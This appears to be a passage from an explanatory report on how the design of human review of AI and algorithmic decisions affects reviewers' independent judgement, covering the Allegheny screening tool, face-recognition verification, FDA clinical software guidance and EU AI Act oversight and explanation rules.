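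Mixing in confident cases has a second and probably larger benefit, because routing otherwise leaves them unchecked. Jain's AI made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that would go to people. The other 125 or so would go unreviewed, and they make up roughly three quarters of the errors that remain in the system with 91.3% accuracy. Changing what reviewers see can't help with these errors, because reviewers never receive those sentences. Checking a random sample of confident cases would at least show the organisation how common such errors are.

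The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain from routing may be somewhat smaller on new material. On Xu's wider set of questions, where they set thresholds on separate data, routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

Routing by confidence works only if the AI's scores tend to be lower when it is wrong. One way to measure this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the questions about suspicious behaviour, Xu and colleagues found that this chance was about 50%, no better than random guessing. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this. Routing would therefore send people an essentially arbitrary selection of cases, in a task where missing an error could be especially serious.

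### Who chooses the evidence

The AI still influences reviewers who see only the evidence, because it chose what to show. In Jain's study, the software ran the fact-checker many times and displayed the best-rated run among those that agreed with the AI's overall verdict. So when the AI was wrong, raters saw quotations it had gathered while reaching that wrong verdict.

This did no detectable harm, which is encouraging, but the result may depend on how the system worked. The researchers had trained the AI to look for evidence both for and against each claim, and the software checked that every quotation was verbatim. Raters could also do their own research online. An AI without such training could pick accurate quotations that all support the same side. Kayser's chest X-ray experiment is a reason to take this risk seriously, because the more factually correct explanations did the most harm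 when the AI was wrong.

Incomplete evidence can also mislead reviewers. In Si's experiment, the ten passages contained everything needed to judge the claim in about 82% of cases. When something was missing, the AI's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people who relied on the passages also did worse. The AI and the reviewer lacked the same information, and hiding the AI's verdict could not supply it.

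Reviewers can't always tell good evidence from bad. Warren and colleagues removed source names so that participants' opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results. Participants guessed how reliable each document was, and some trusted documents that contained statistics. An AI that tended to choose passages with numbers could gain their trust without being more accurate.

Designers can reduce the influence of the AI's choice of evidence by collecting the evidence with a separate search tool that has no access to the AI's verdict, and by naming each source. They can also ask some reviewers to find their own evidence for a sample of cases. If those reviewers catch errors that the others miss, the AI's choice of evidence is probably hiding them.

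## What deployed systems and laws require reviewers to see

Some organisations already hide an algorithm's output from people whose independent judgement they want to protect. American and European rules mostly favour disclosure, because they treat access to the basis of a recommendation as part of genuine human review.

### A score that investigators never see

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each child from 1 to 20 based on more than 100 factors from county records, including child protection, mental health and jail records. The first version estimated how likely a child was to be placed in care within two years if the county investigated, and how likely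 another report was if it didn't. Staff see only the highest score among the children on the report.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), call screeners and supervisors must generate the score before they finalise their decision. Nobody else can see it, including the courts and any investigator who later visits the home.

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the scores were kept from investigators "so as not to bias them". The county's own document puts more weight on stigma, the harm of wrongly marking a family as dangerous. It says the county controls access to the scores to reduce this risk, and trains call screeners to understand confirmation bias.

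The racial gap in scores is another argument for withholding them from investigators. By the end of 2017, 47% of black children had received a score of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. If some of that gap comes from bias in the underlying records, showing investigators the score would let the same bias influence a second decision.

Investigators can still infer a little about the score from a supervisor's decision to investigate. The tool flags the highest-risk reports for investigation by default, but supervisors can override the flag. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that supervisors followed the flag 61% of the time and also sent 31% of low-scoring reports for investigation. If supervisors had always followed the tool, investigators could have inferred much more from receiving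 a case.

### Hiding the score as a way to test the tool

The county commissioned Stanford University to evaluate the tool. The researchers compared about 31,000 children reported before its introduction with about 34,000 reported afterwards. In the later group, a larger share of the children selected for investigation needed further help. They counted a child as needing help if the county opened a case or, failing that, if someone reported the child again within 60 days.

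This result is more convincing because investigators couldn't see the score. If they had, they might have opened more cases just because the scores were high, and the tool would have seemed to find more children in need whether or not it did. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period could have affected the result.

Keeping the score from the courts has a similar benefit. The tool is trained to predict placements, which judges decide and which the county describes as reasonably independent of its own child welfare system. If judges saw the scores and deferred to them, high scores would help cause the placements they predicted. The tool would then look more accurate, and any later version trained on those placements would partly learn the effects of the earlier scores. This seems to be one of the better reasons for the policy, though the county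 doesn't give it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether hiding the score improves investigations. Investigators couldn't see a score before or after the tool was introduced, so the Stanford evaluation couldn't compare those who saw it with those who didn't. Hiding it may have drawbacks, since a score that summarises 21 sources of data could alert an investigator to something a home visit would miss. In 2019 the county was considering whether to change the policy. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes call screeners and supervisors as the tool's users but doesn't say whether investigators are still denied the score.

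### Blind verification of face recognition

Police who search for a suspect with face recognition software get a list of possible matches. One person reviews the list, and a second may verify the first person's choice. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a talk to lawyers, lists questions to ask about such cases, including whether the two reviewers were blind to each other's decisions. The talk is not evidence that police forces work this way.

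A second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision may still know what the software suggested. If both reviewers saw the same candidate at the top of the same list, as the fingerprint examiners did, the software would influence both of them even if neither knew the other's decision. To check the software as well as the first reviewer, the second reviewer would need to see the pair of photographs without any rank or score, preferably mixed with other pairs.

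Even a person who has never seen the software's output can repeat its mistakes. Fitzgerald points out that an innocent suspect found through a face search will tend to look like the real offender, because the software searches for resemblance. A witness who then picks that suspect from a set of photographs may seem to confirm the match independently, but the same resemblance could have caused both errors. A mistaken fingerprint match doesn't create this problem, since there is no reason for the wrong person to look like the offender.

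Hiding the output can't fix this, so some rules require a different kind of evidence. Fitzgerald reports that a 2023 Detroit Police Department directive forbids arrests based only on face recognition and an eyewitness identification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also argues that having a human confirm the software's results is not enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct it.

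### The American exemption for software that shows its basis

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act gives developers a reason to show clinicians the basis for their software's recommendations. The Act exempts software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if the software meets four criteria. The fourth is that it must be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

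The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, explained how it interprets these criteria in guidance issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other approaches if these also make independent review possible. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends providing:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input
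- a plain-language account of how it works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing data

Only the last of these has to be in the output itself. The rest can be in the software or its labelling, which includes accompanying documents. The list doesn't include a confidence score for each case or a written argument for the recommendation. The FDA does say it helps if the software shows clinicians how it applied its logic to the patient, for instance by listing which criteria in a treatment guideline the patient meets.

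This is a more sensible "basis" than a fluent justification of the software's verdict. A doctor can check a patient's test results against a published guideline, much as participants in the maze experiments could check whether a route passed through a wall. But a summary of clinical studies shows only how often the software is right in general, so it helps no more than a calibrated score in identifying the patients for whom the software is wrong.

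The exemption's first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, so tools like those in the mole and chest X-ray experiments are devices however well they explain their recommendations. Software that fails the fourth criterion because it gives recommendations without their basis can still be sold legally, but it has to meet the requirements for medical devices.

Software that shows only evidence may fit the exemption well. The FDA's examples of exempt functions include matching a patient's records to clinical guidelines or relevant published studies, provided the software also meets the fourth criterion. Such a tool does not have to give a single verdict that the doctor could copy.

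### Time pressure and automation bias

In its guidance, the FDA recognises that clinicians may show automation bias, either by following wrong advice from software or by failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says this bias grows when there is little time, so it doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the previous version placed this limit under the third criterion, and that the FDA still hasn't explained exactly which decisions are time-critical. In one of the FDA's examples, though, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can escape regulation, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours can't.

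The reasoning assumes that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation and have enough time to study it will judge independently. Time surely helps, but the experiments suggest that it often isn't enough. Jain's fact-checkers could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet the AI's reasons and verdict still misled them, and Kayser's results suggest that making explanations truthful wouldn't solve the problem either.

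The FDA says developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could measure whether clinicians understand the display but not how the software's output affects their decisions, which matters most. A better test would include cases the software gets wrong and compare clinicians who see its output with clinicians who don't.

### European rules on oversight

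The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output and disregard it. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article from the research lab of the French data protection authority, explains that overseers must be able to detect errors, depart from the AI's output or stop the system. They must also be aware of biases such as excessive trust.

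Awareness is probably a weak protection. Warnings didn't prevent overreliance in Jain's study, and telling people that an AI was overconfident didn't improve their overall results in Li's.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

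Barot describes a December 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision, even though a bank employee formally decided whether to grant each loan. Employees systematically followed the score, which came from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks.

A high rate of agreement with a score doesn't usually show whether employees are checking it, but employees who never depart from the score let through every error in it. Adding an explanation wouldn't make their review meaningful if they still followed the score every time.

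Barot compares several ways of combining human and machine judgement, and favours two that let people form their own view. In one, the person considers the case before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the other, the person and the AI decide separately, and someone else settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. Barot's article comes from a regulator's lab and is not an official interpretation of the law, but it suggests that temporarily withholding the AI's output can be compatible with human oversight.

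In Barot's view, routing doesn't comply with EU data protection law or the AI Act unless it includes several layers of human involvement, because the routing software is itself an automated system. If that is right, a European organisation could struggle to use the policy that performed best in Agarwal's experiment, at least for high-risk decisions.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision about them that it based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The explanations must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't cover AI used as a safety component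 in critical infrastructure.

It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX of the Act, and the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, which suggests that the right already exists. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed until December 2027, so people may find it hard to use the right before then.

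Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles the person affected to an explanation after the decision. It doesn't require the reviewer to read the AI's reasons beforehand. The explanation doesn't have to include the AI's reasons either, since the "main elements of the decision" could be the reviewer's own grounds. For example, a bank could explain that an employee assessed an application first, that the AI's score then matched that assessment, and that the applicant's existing debts were the main reason for refusal.

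The table separates what each rule requires to exist from what has to reach the person making the decision.

| Rule | What must exist | What the decision-maker must be able to see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption, as the FDA interprets it | Account of the software's purpose, inputs, methods, data and test results | The basis of the recommendation, including relevant facts about the patient and known gaps | Before the final decision |
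| EU duty of human oversight | Means to detect errors, override the output or stop the system | Enough for the overseer to interpret the output | While the system is in use |
| EU right to an explanation | Explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing specified | After the decision |

None of these rules seems to prevent an organisation from asking reviewers for a first judgement before showing them anything from the AI. The US exemption appears to rule out hiding the basis for the AI's output until the decision is final. The EU rules require that someone be able to interpret and override the output, but that could be the person who settles disagreements, so the first reviewer could work without seeing it. Regulators and courts have not yet tested that arrangement under the AI Act.

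### Reasons for appeal and audit

Explanations can be valuable to the people affected by a decision even if they make reviewers worse at catching mistakes. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing the reasons for it. A rejected applicant also knows things the reviewer doesn't. If the reason for refusal is an unpaid loan and the applicant repaid it last year, a one-sentence explanation is enough to expose the mistake.

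Auditors can also use explanations to look for patterns across many cases. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations didn't significantly protect clinicians judging individual patients from a biased AI, but an auditor who read several hundred of those explanations together might notice the same irrelevant feature recurring.

An organisation can record the AI's verdict, score and rationale when the AI produces them, and give them to auditors and affected people later. The timing matters because a language model asked months later to explain a decision could give a plausible account unrelated to how it reached that decision. Even a rationale written on the day may only justify a verdict already reached, as GPT-4V's explanations of skin images did, so an auditor shouldn't assume that it describes how the AI worked.

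An official who hears an appeal is also a reviewer, and a persuasive AI rationale could mislead them as it might have misled the first reviewer. They could decide the case afresh from the evidence and the applicant's objections, and only then read the AI's reasons. Otherwise they may repeat the original mistake with more confidence.

Keeping records can itself pressure reviewers to agree with the AI. In Allegheny County, supervisors can override the tool's flag for the highest-risk reports, but the county documents and reviews each override. This oversight is reasonable for such a serious decision, but it means that if an override later proves wrong, there is a record that the supervisor went against the tool's recommendation. Barot similarly argues that if an organisation would blame the algorithm for a bad outcome, the safest course for the employee is to follow it.

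Supervisors in Allegheny County overrode the flag in more than a third of cases, so they evidently didn't feel bound by it. Elsewhere, pressure to agree with the AI could undo much of the benefit of hiding its reasons. One remedy is to review a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the AI as closely as those in which they overrode it, so that agreeing is no longer a way to avoid scrutiny.
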